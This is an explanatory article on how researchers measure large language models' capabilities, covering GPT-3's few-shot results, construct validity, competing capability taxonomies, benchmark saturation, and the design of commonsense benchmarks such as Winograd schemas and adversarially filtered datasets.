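# Measuring the broad capabilities of large language models: commonsense, spatial and temporal reasoning, and theory of mind

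## Why GPT-3 was hard to measure

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After training on billions of words, it can answer questions, translate, summarise, write code and do sums, although nobody programmed it specifically for any of these tasks. To measure what a model can do and how well, researchers decide which abilities matter, score its answers to a set of problems, and infer from the scores how it will do on problems they have not tried. The need for such measurement became pressing in 2020 with GPT-3, a model from the American company OpenAI. Users could give GPT-3 almost any task by describing it in ordinary words, so testing it on one task revealed little about how it would do on the rest.

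All of this rests on one operation. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. For a sentence that appears in the notes of Stanford CS324, a university course on language models, the product is:

P(the mouse ate the cheese) = P(the) × P(mouse | the) × P(ate | the mouse) × P(the | the mouse ate) × P(cheese | the mouse ate the)

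The vertical bar means "given". To produce text, the program picks a next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities, so that the token that came next in the training text becomes more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, had 1.5 billion.

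### One task, one score

Most earlier systems did one job. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how developers usually built them. They collected examples of correct behaviour on a task, trained a system to imitate them, and tested it on similar examples they had held back. The paper calls the resulting systems "narrow experts" rather than "competent generalists".

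One score could be enough to measure a system built for one task. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traced this practice to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, which spread through speech recognition and machine translation with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The framework combined a public set of training data, competitors working on the same task, and a referee who scored their entries. The score was informative because the test resembled the job. Someone buying software to transcribe telephone calls learns most of what matters from the share of words it gets wrong on calls it was not trained on. But the score held only for inputs like those in the test, and Radford and colleagues pointed to captioning and reading systems that behaved erratically on more varied material.

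They also express the difference between narrow and general systems as a formula. A narrow system estimates P(output | input). A general one has to estimate P(output | input, task), because the right response to a paragraph depends on whether the user wants a summary or a French translation. The task can be written in the same text as the input. This gives the tester a second thing to vary, and the list of possible tasks has no natural end.

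### Giving GPT-3 a task by prompt

The standard way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues. They used three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the problem, such as a request to add two numbers followed by "What is 48 plus 76?". A one-shot prompt also contains one worked example. A few-shot prompt contains as many worked examples as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

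It remained unclear whether such examples teach the model a new task or help it recognise one from its training. Brown and colleagues expected the answer to differ by task. They thought that unscrambling artificially jumbled words was probably new to the model, but that its knowledge of French must have come from training.

GPT-3's scores depended heavily on the prompt. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions from Google searches, it answered 14.4% correctly zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the missing last word of a passage, a single example lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.5%, while a longer series raised it to 86.4%. GPT-3 probably needed several examples to infer that the answer should be exactly one word. It was therefore unclear which of the three scores best measured its ability to complete a passage, a problem that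 did not arise for systems that did one task in one fixed format. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot, or sometimes zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with people, but they gave most prominence to few-shot results.

### What the original tests found

The paper grouped its tests into nine categories. The table gives a stronger and a weaker few-shot result from each, with the best earlier result in brackets. Most of those earlier results came from systems trained for the specific task. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and CoQA, which uses F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

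| Group | Stronger result | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing text | LAMBADA, last word of a passage: 86.4 (68.0) | HellaSwag, most sensible ending: 79.3 (85.6) |
| Factual questions from memory | TriviaQA: 71.2 (68.0) | Natural Questions: 29.9 (44.5) |
| Translation | German to English: 40.6 (40.2) | English to Romanian: 21.0 (38.5) |
| Ambiguous pronouns | Winograd: 88.6 (90.1) | Winogrande, a harder set: 77.7 (84.6) |
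| Commonsense and science questions | PIQA, everyday physics: 82.8 (79.4) | ARC Challenge, school science: 51.5 (78.5) |
| Reading comprehension | CoQA, conversation about a text: 85.0 (90.7) | RACE, high-school English exams: 46.8 (90.0) |
| SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests | COPA, causes and effects: 92.0 (94.8) | WiC, same word, same meaning?: 49.4 (76.1) |
| Inference between two sentences | RTE: 69.0 (92.5) | ANLI, round 3: almost half of the way from chance to the best earlier result |
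| Tasks new to the paper | Two-digit addition: 100 | Spelling a reversed word forwards: 0.4 |

GPT-3 did best on tasks that resembled continuing a text or recalling a fact, and worst on tasks where it had to compare two passages. In WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question and none scored much higher than that, which makes a poorly chosen prompt a less likely explanation. They suspected that the cause was the model's design, which processes text only from left to right, but did not test this. They also doubted that the supervised translation systems in their comparison were the best available, so the translation figures need some caution.

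GPT-3 beat the previous record on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, but still had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis also probed this kind of weakness in 2020. The PIQA score was itself in doubt, because OpenAI had meant to remove test questions from the training data but a fault in the filter left some in. A later check flagged 29% of PIQA as possibly contaminated, meaning that those questions or close copies of them might have been in the training text. The score fell by about three points when only the unflagged questions were counted. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier, but they could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

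GPT-3's fluent writing also made its abilities harder to judge by impression. Participants in the United States who tried to tell short GPT-3 news articles from human-written ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An average of all these scores would have been hard to interpret. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly ahead of the 69.0 of BERT-Large, an earlier, fine-tuned model. But GPT-3's average combines 92.0 on COPA with a result at chance on WiC, so it would badly mislead somebody who needed a tool for comparing the wording of contracts. Brown and colleagues did plot an average over 42 benchmarks, but they warned against treating it as rigorous.

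Raji and colleagues thought a bigger collection of tasks would not solve the problem. They compared general-purpose test collections to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world, with one room for carrots, another for tall things, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argued that collections such as SuperGLUE gather whatever tasks are available, whereas a real test of general ability would choose tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. They said the collections were not useless, but adding tasks without a plan makes a collection larger and still leaves out much of what a general test should cover.

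### From a score to a capability

The addition test is simple enough to show the difference between measurement and inference. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 random pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 and asked GPT-3 for each sum. Each question, with the rule that only the exact answer counts, is an **item**. The fixed set of items and its scoring rule form a **benchmark**, and a collection of benchmarks, such as SuperGLUE, is a suite. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of the sums right. This figure is its **performance**, meaning how often a model succeeds on a given set of items under given conditions. Performance is easy to measure here, because with 2,000 items the random choice of pairs would rarely shift the figure by more than two points.

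The claim that GPT-3 can add goes well beyond its test scores. It attributes to the model a **capability**, a lasting property that explains success across many different items, including ones nobody has tried. The scores give reason to doubt that GPT-3 has this capability. It was right every time when adding two-digit numbers, but only about a quarter of the time with four digits and a tenth of the time with five. Someone who has learned the school method makes more mistakes on longer sums, but their accuracy seldom drops so sharply.

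A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit sums, so GPT-3 could hardly have memorised them in that form. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign of real computation. Neither finding settles whether GPT-3 was really computing. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum and would miss the same numbers in, for example, a table of calories, and a program that adds each column separately would also miss carries. The evidence supports little more than the claim that GPT-3 usually adds numbers of up to three digits correctly when given examples.

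**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the capability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A weak link between any two of these parts weakens the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon. The items in a benchmark are also only a sample of the possible ones, and a poor sample can mislead however large it is.

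We already know roughly which abilities go together in people, so a short arithmetic test can support a broad conclusion about a person. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) examines the problems that arise when researchers apply the same vocabulary to language models. On the nomological account in its title, a test is valid if its scores correlate with scores for other abilities in the way that a theory predicts. Addition scores, for instance, should correlate more closely with subtraction scores than with spelling scores. A rival account, advanced by the psychologist Samuel Messick in 1989, bases validity on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its interpretation and use. On that account, a score of 80% on random sums plainly does not justify letting the model total an invoice.

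### The capability surface

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3 under rules that keep speakers anonymous. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion, including a debate on whether GPT-3 understands language. One participant spoke of the model's large "capability surface", which included summarising, chatting, searching, and writing code and essays. This range of abilities makes it hard to work out what people will use the model for and to make sure those uses are safe. Because GPT-3 accepts arbitrary inputs, nobody can anticipate all of its behaviour.

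A rough calculation bears this out. GPT-3 kept GPT-2's way of dividing text, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a prompt could hold 2,048 of them. That allows 50,257^2,048 different full-length prompts, a number with more than 9,600 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible remainder is still far beyond listing. (A pocket calculator also accepts more sums than anyone could check. Its designers can vouch for it anyway, because they know the procedure it follows, and for GPT-3 nobody had such a procedure to reason from.)

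Two of the workshop report's authors returned to the problem with colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that a capability can stay unknown until some input happens to elicit it. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play. Players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject, so a product built for one purpose still had GPT-3's full range of capabilities.

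Developers also couldn't test a small model and extrapolate. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved under 1% of three-digit addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter version solved 8%, and the full model solved 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to forecast than a seasonal average. A tester who dropped addition from the tests after the small models failed would have missed the skill in the full model.

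OpenAI responded in 2020 by controlling access to GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) offered the model through a general "text in, text out" interface, invited users to help explore its strengths and limits, and admitted that it could not anticipate all the consequences. Before an application could go live, the company reviewed how it would use the model, asking among other things how open-ended and risky the application was and who would use it.

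The workshop summary similarly listed, among its open research questions, what kinds of tests could qualify a model like GPT-3 as safe or unsafe for use in particular contexts. This framing ties safety to a particular use and drops the idea of a model that is safe in general. Some participants observed that applications differ enormously in risk, and contrasted detecting fixed patterns in text with managing a suicide hotline. Passing a test for the first job is almost no evidence that a model is safe for the second. A list of benchmark scores like GPT-3's does not answer the workshop's question, because nothing in the list connects those scores to success in a particular job.

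Unlike GPT-3, the leading models of 2026 take in images as well as text, use software tools and work through long tasks in many steps. Three-digit sums can no longer be used to distinguish them. Testers have more to measure, and a score now depends on the tools and working time they allow as well as on the prompt. Bean and colleagues note that models are quickly exhausting the standard benchmarks and that attention is shifting to general abilities, whose definitions are most disputed. Researchers still often report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

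## Choosing the capabilities to measure

Nobody can test a general model on everything, so researchers have to choose what to measure. Some gather many tasks and hope that together they represent the rest. Others start from a theory of the abilities that make up intelligence and then look for tasks that test each one. The choice affects whether they test commonsense, spatial reasoning, temporal reasoning or **theory of mind**. Theory of mind means working out what others believe, want, know or feel, and using that to explain or predict what they do.

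### Sampling many tasks

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) a few months after GPT-3. Its multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and students collected them from exams and practice tests available free online. This in effect limited MMLU to subjects in which people already took written tests. It therefore covers school and professional knowledge well, but leaves out abilities that schools don't test because almost every pupil has them, such as realising that someone who was out of the room did not see what happened there.

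BIG-bench (2022) used an open call to collect 204 tasks from about 450 authors. The organisers wanted tasks they believed the models of the time could not do. Anyone who suspected a weakness could write a test for it, so the tasks were more varied than a small team could have produced, but the gaps depended on who volunteered and what interested them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out another drawback of merging many tests. The merged set covers more levels of difficulty, but an average over all its items no longer measures any particular ability.

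Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), reversed the usual order of work by mapping the possible uses of a language model before choosing any data. They described each use, or "scenario", by its task, subject area and language, such as answering questions about books in English. They then picked 16 core scenarios for breadth, value to users and feasibility, and tried to score each on seven measures: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They were able to score 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure.

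The additional measures could change a model's results considerably. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, answered 72.6% of questions correctly on a test about stories, the third-best result. Its score fell to 38.9% when the testers made small changes to the text, such as adding typing errors. Liang and colleagues also made models easier to compare. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96%. Far stronger models have since replaced the 30 that HELM tested in 2022, but they are also hard to compare if they are tested on different scenarios.

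Because HELM's map came first, its makers could list what they had left out, including every language except English and any measure of trustworthiness. The scenarios they included also have gaps. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM as one of the better large suites but notes that its only test of sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, consists of English film reviews. A good score on those reviews is weak evidence that a model can judge the sentiment of complaints to a bank. HELM is mainly a map of uses. It adds seven groups of more specialised tests, including one for world and commonsense knowledge and another for reasoning, but no group is named for space, time or other people's minds.

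### Starting from a theory of cognition

Five years after MMLU, Hendrycks instead chose capabilities from a psychological model of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI with at least the range and level of mental ability found in a well-educated adult. To check a system against that definition, the paper uses the abilities listed in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has shaped most major intelligence tests since about 2000. Psychologists built the model by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together.

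The model has three layers, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory ones, among them smell and touch, and arranged the rest into ten domains worth 10% each:

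- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%. Stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, which can't be seen from the total. Theory of mind is worth only 2%, so a model could fail every question about other people's beliefs and still score 98%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

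Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and holding back a habitual response). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The paper also proposes a protocol for comparing systems with a sample of adults on each faculty.

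Zhou and colleagues designed their list, ADeLe, to describe test items as well as models. For each dimension they wrote a scale of **demand levels**, which express how much of an ability an item requires, from 0 for none to "5+". The version in *Nature* followed the preprint in April 2026. The 18 dimensions fall into three groups:

- Eleven are cognitive abilities: attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows and doesn't know; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; and spatio-physical reasoning.
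- Five are kinds of knowledge: everyday life, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences such as mathematics, and applied sciences such as medicine and law.
- Two make an item harder for other reasons: how unusual it is, and its volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to finish it.

A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

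The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published AI capability indicators in June 2025. The indicators are nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Experts decide which level AI has reached on each scale. In a 2026 essay defending its own approach, the ADeLe Team objects that the resulting profiles are not based on experimental results, but acknowledges that the OECD's simpler method is a useful addition for policymakers.

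### Where the four capabilities fall

The table shows where each scheme puts the four capabilities. For the OECD it gives the nearest scales, judged by their names.

| Scheme | Commonsense | Spatial reasoning | Temporal reasoning | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Own line under general knowledge | Split between working memory (finding one's way) and visual processing (rotating and folding shapes) | No line; a question about duration appears under commonsense | Own line under on-the-spot reasoning |
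| Burnell and colleagues | Knowledge under memory; its use under problem solving | Lines under perception, memory and problem solving | Lines under memory and problem solving | Own line under social cognition |
| Zhou and colleagues (ADeLe) | No scale; spread over everyday knowledge, spatio-physical reasoning and others | Own scale, for spatio-physical reasoning | No scale | Shares a scale with social cognition |
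| OECD | No scale; nearest are problem solving and knowledge, learning and memory | No scale; nearest are vision and robotic intelligence | No scale; nearest is problem solving | No scale; nearest is social interaction |

Commonsense is the hardest capability to classify because the word covers both facts and what people do with them. Burnell and colleagues put knowing that glass is brittle under memory, and working out what will happen to a dropped bottle under problem solving. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, put a question about a dropped bottle under general knowledge. Two testers could therefore both report results for commonsense while measuring different things.

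Listing a capability also does not guarantee that suitable tests for it exist. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, drawn mainly from the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. Most of the benchmarks were at level 0 for mind modelling and for spatio-physical reasoning, so a model could do well on them without either ability. Only about 300 items could be used to estimate models' ability in mind modelling, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about those estimates. Part of the shortage arose because they used only text, and many spatial tests need pictures. This does not explain the shortage of theory of mind items, since testers can examine theory of mind with a short written story.

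DeepMind's researchers noticed a similar gap. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the post that introduced the framework, named social cognition as one of the five faculties that most lacked good tests, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones. The two judgements are not fully independent, because two of ADeLe's authors commented on DeepMind's paper.

ADeLe has no scale for temporal reasoning. Several of its 20 benchmarks, including TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason, are presented as tests of temporal reasoning, but their items can only be rated on scales made for other abilities.

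### Deciding what belongs on the list

These researchers' reasons for including or excluding an ability amount to four conditions. The ability must be distinguishable from the others, allow for items at several levels, matter for how people use models, and make sense for a machine.

Zhou and colleagues suggest checking whether two dimensions are distinct by trying to write an item that demands a lot of one and little of the other. In the Sally-Anne test, a standard test of false belief, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be at level 4 for mind modelling, but it needs no arithmetic. A puzzle about which As are Bs can be at level 4 for logic and level 0 for mind modelling. If nobody can write such an item, the two dimensions are probably the same.

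Correlations are less decisive. Only two pairs of ADeLe dimensions had ratings that correlated above 0.8, and even that allows for items that are high on one dimension and at zero on the other. A strong correlation may simply reflect the combinations that test writers favour. Correlations between models' scores can also mislead. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) studied 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one general factor, meaning that models good at one benchmark tended to be good at the others. Yet language models still struggled with tasks that people find trivial. The ADeLe Team explains that methods such as factor analysis can miss an ability if every model in the sample has it, or every model lacks it, because it then accounts for none of the differences between their scores.

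By the same standard, temporal reasoning is a borderline case. Working out when a four-hour train journey that starts at 22:30 will end is mostly arithmetic. Judging that baking bread takes longer than making a sandwich requires everyday knowledge. Putting the events of a jumbled story in order takes comprehension and logic. If every question about time can be broken down into other capabilities like this, a separate scale adds nothing. But a model could be good at arithmetic and logic and still lose track of the order of events in a long account, and a profile without a separate score for time would not show that. Reporting results on temporal items separately takes little work and guards against this, whichever list of capabilities a tester adopts.

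An ability must be measurable at several levels, which rules out any for which testers can write only easy or only impossible items. ADeLe gives three example items for every level of its scales, which shows at least that items can be written for each level. Benchmarks often lack this range. Zhou and colleagues found uniformly low demands in the temporal reasoning tests TimeQA, TimeDial, MCTACO and Date Arithmetic. Harder questions about time are easy to imagine, so the weakness of these tests is no reason to exclude temporal reasoning.

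There is less evidence that an ability matters in use. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated interactions with people. Both expectations are reasonable, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. For now, a tester with a particular job in mind should probably start from the mistakes that would be serious in that job.

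### A hard case: processing speed

Speed is a broad ability in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a tenth of their total score. Their speed tests include finding a number in a list, copying a passage, reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each received 3 of the 10 points. Both could read, write and do simple sums quickly, but GPT-5 was slow with images and sound and often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

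Speed easily meets three of the conditions. It is distinct from accuracy, since a model can be right and slow. It can be tested at any number of levels by changing the time limit. It also matters in practice. A driverless car must spot a hazard in time, and Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

Speed is doubtful as a capability because a capability is supposed to be a lasting property of the model, and speed changes with the chips and the network even when the model's parameters stay the same. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, because a better strategy solves a problem sooner, but they leave it off their list of faculties and recommend measuring it on every task instead. Zhou and colleagues do not consider processing speed very informative about AI systems. Their volume dimension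 does involve time, but it is the time a person would need, so it is a property of the item and does not depend on the model's hardware.

DeepMind's solution seems the best of these. A test report can give the time taken next to the score, with the hardware and settings, and leave speed out of the capability profile. Removing the speed domain has little effect on the totals. GPT-5 would have 54 of 90 points, or 60% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 would stay at 27%.

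### Do human categories fit machines?

All these lists draw on the study of people, but a language model did not acquire its abilities as a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a definition of human-level AI has to start with humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. That justifies using human abilities as a standard to reach, but it does not show that abilities correlated in people are also correlated in machines. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, GPT-4 had 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning, which would be very strange in a well-educated adult.

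Burnell and colleagues make the more modest claim that their faculties describe what a system can accomplish, without specifying how. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. Their list already includes one such ability, reading text directly as tokens, whereas people must see or touch writing to read it. They regard the list as a starting point for revision.

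Researchers disagree about whether tests of a model's memory should follow human psychology. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues avoid the distinction because it comes from mechanisms in the human brain. They prefer to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory for much the same reason that they leave out processing speed, while Haznitrama and colleagues include a test of spatial working memory adapted from neuropsychology. Hendrycks and colleagues measure working memory and long-term storage separately because they believe the difference exposes a real weakness, which is that models cannot store anything new. Developers compensate by putting very long texts into the prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to fail on jobs with weeks of accumulated material. If they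 are right, the human distinction is useful for testing models even though a model has nothing like a human memory system.

The ADeLe Team offers a way to settle such disputes by experiment. It found that the initial choice of dimensions matters fairly little, provided that researchers then check which ones help predict a model's success on real tasks. This is more convincing than an appeal to psychology, since researchers can drop human categories that don't help predict how models perform. But the check works only for dimensions on the initial list, and only with enough test items for each. ADeLe has too few items on mind modelling to assess that dimension well.

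### When a benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them or shows progress. SuperGLUE, the collection of language tests on which GPT-3 averaged 71.8, is an early example. Its makers released it in 2019 because models had overtaken non-expert people on its predecessor, GLUE, and they estimated human performance on it at 89.8. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, and SuperGLUE too had lost most of its use for comparing the best models.

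Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose, and they rose faster. François Chollet and colleagues designed it as a set of puzzles that people can solve but AI at the time could not. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best models scored 3.0% in May 2025. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues still cited the benchmark as an example of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. By July 2026, the top score was above 90%.

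A rise like this might come from a better general ability to infer rules, from training on very similar puzzles, or from both, and the score alone doesn't show which. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using new ones of the same kind to find out. They also define each ability by a description of the task, so testers can replace a saturated set of items without changing the list of abilities. Saturation is a reason to write new rule-finding items rather than to stop measuring the ability.

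The new items have to demand more of the capability being measured. Zhou and colleagues warn against making a test harder by bundling easy questions. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple additions right, and a tester groups the sums in tens and gives credit only when all ten are correct. If the errors are independent, the score falls to about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6), although the individual sums are no harder. ADeLe records the extra length under volume and leaves the rating for quantitative reasoning unchanged.

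ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, so its developers can add levels as models improve. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their battery had too few extremely difficult items. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, answered 84.3% of the items correctly, and the best models of that time often succeeded even at level 5. The ADeLe Team has since asked other researchers to help build a new version for the much stronger models that followed.

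## Testing commonsense reasoning

Commonsense is everyday knowledge of objects, people and events, together with the inferences people draw from it. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) includes a prompt that requires both. In the prompt, your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo when you were born, and the model has to continue the text. The sensible continuation is that you were born in Barcelona. To reach it, a model must know that babies are born where their mothers are and apply that to this family. Writers seldom state this fact because every reader already knows it.

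Commonsense reasoning differs from both factual recall and formal logic. Naming the capital of Japan takes only recall, because the answer appears in many documents. In formal logic, a conclusion follows from the form of the premises, whatever they are about. Commonsense conclusions are usually only likely, and one more detail can overturn them. For example, a dropped glass will probably break, unless it lands on a thick carpet.

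People can have plenty of commonsense and still be unwilling to reason from premises alone. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. His refusal to reason from the premises does not show that he lacked commonsense.

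### The main kinds of item

The best-known commonsense item is the Winograd schema. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed it as a test for machines in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), and named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used such a sentence in 1972. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or phrase, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to:

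- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The model has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People answer by imagining one object going into the other.

The second sentence is meant to prevent a **shortcut**, a surface cue that gives the right answer without the capability being tested. Suppose a program ignores meaning and picks whichever noun it has encountered more often near words such as "fit". Those words are the same in both sentences, so the program picks the same noun twice and gets one right. It therefore scores 50%, no better than guessing. If credit requires getting both sentences in a pair right, the program scores zero and random guessing scores 25%.

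Even with a twin sentence, a program can still use the word that changes as a shortcut. Levesque and colleagues gave the example of a racing car that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. Racing cars go with "fast" in almost any text, so word association solves both versions. A good schema needs a changed word that fits either noun equally well. "Big" and "small" come close, since trophies and suitcases both come in all sizes.

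Experts wrote the original schemas, but there were fewer than 300, too few to train a system on. Later benchmarks contain thousands of items written by paid members of the public. The table describes four of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model sees | Choices | Source of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (2019) | A sentence with a blank, usually written as one of a pair | 2 | The other noun or name in the sentence |
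| PIQA (2019) | A practical goal | 2 | People, who alter a correct method slightly |
| HellaSwag (2019) | The opening of a description of some activity | 4 | A language model |
| Social IQa (2019) | A short event and a question about someone's motives, reactions or next step | 3 | People, and right answers to other questions about the same event |

One PIQA question asks how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and stop squeezing, so that suction lifts the yolk, while the wrong answer is to keep pushing. The two answers share most of their words, so a model needs some knowledge of air pressure, or training data that describes the trick, to choose between them.

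Social IQa takes wrong answers to one question from the right answers to another question about the same event. Suppose Alex drops a dish of food on the floor. "Mop it up" answers what Alex will do next, and "clumsy" answers how others would describe Alex, so each can serve as a wrong answer to the other question. Because people wrote both as right answers, style doesn't reveal which one is wrong. The questions overlap with theory of mind, but many require only knowledge of how people usually behave.

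### Adversarial filtering

People who write wrong answers by the thousand leave traces, such as a habit of making them shorter or putting "not" in them. Language models leave traces of their own. Adversarial filtering is a procedure for removing items that a machine can solve from such traces. Rowan Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag with it, in these steps:

1. Collect openings with their true endings. Zellers and colleagues took theirs from captions to videos and from the how-to site WikiHow.
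2. Have a language model write a large stock of false endings for each opening.
3. Split the items at random into two parts, and train a second model, the classifier, on one part to tell true endings from false ones.
4. Run the classifier on the other part. Where it spots a false ending easily, swap in one from the stock that it finds harder to reject.
5. Split the items afresh, train a new classifier and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
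6. Have people check the items that remain, and keep those in which they can recognise the true ending.

When HellaSwag came out, people answered more than 95% of its questions correctly. BERT-Large answered less than half correctly, even though it had first been trained on HellaSwag items.

WinoGrande used a variant that deletes items without writing new ones. It trained many simple classifiers on random samples of the data and tested each one on the remaining items. It treated an item as too easy if more than three quarters of the predictions for it were correct. For example, if 40 classifiers are tested on an item and 34 of them (85%) get it right, the item is a candidate for removal, even if a human reader would consider it a good question.

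Filtering makes a benchmark hard for the particular classifier in the loop, but the same items may be easy for a newer model. This happened to SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, which BERT nearly solved within months of its release. Filtering also favors items with the wrong answer marked as correct, because a classifier will tend to get them "wrong". Only the human check at the end can remove these items, so its quality is important.

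### Faulty and guessable items

Davis later surveyed the field in *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023). He counted 139 commonsense benchmarks, 102 of them text-based. Many had flawed items, and many aspects of commonsense appeared in none of them. He concluded that researchers had no reliable way to measure how much commonsense an AI system has, and argued that carefully checking every item was worth the effort.

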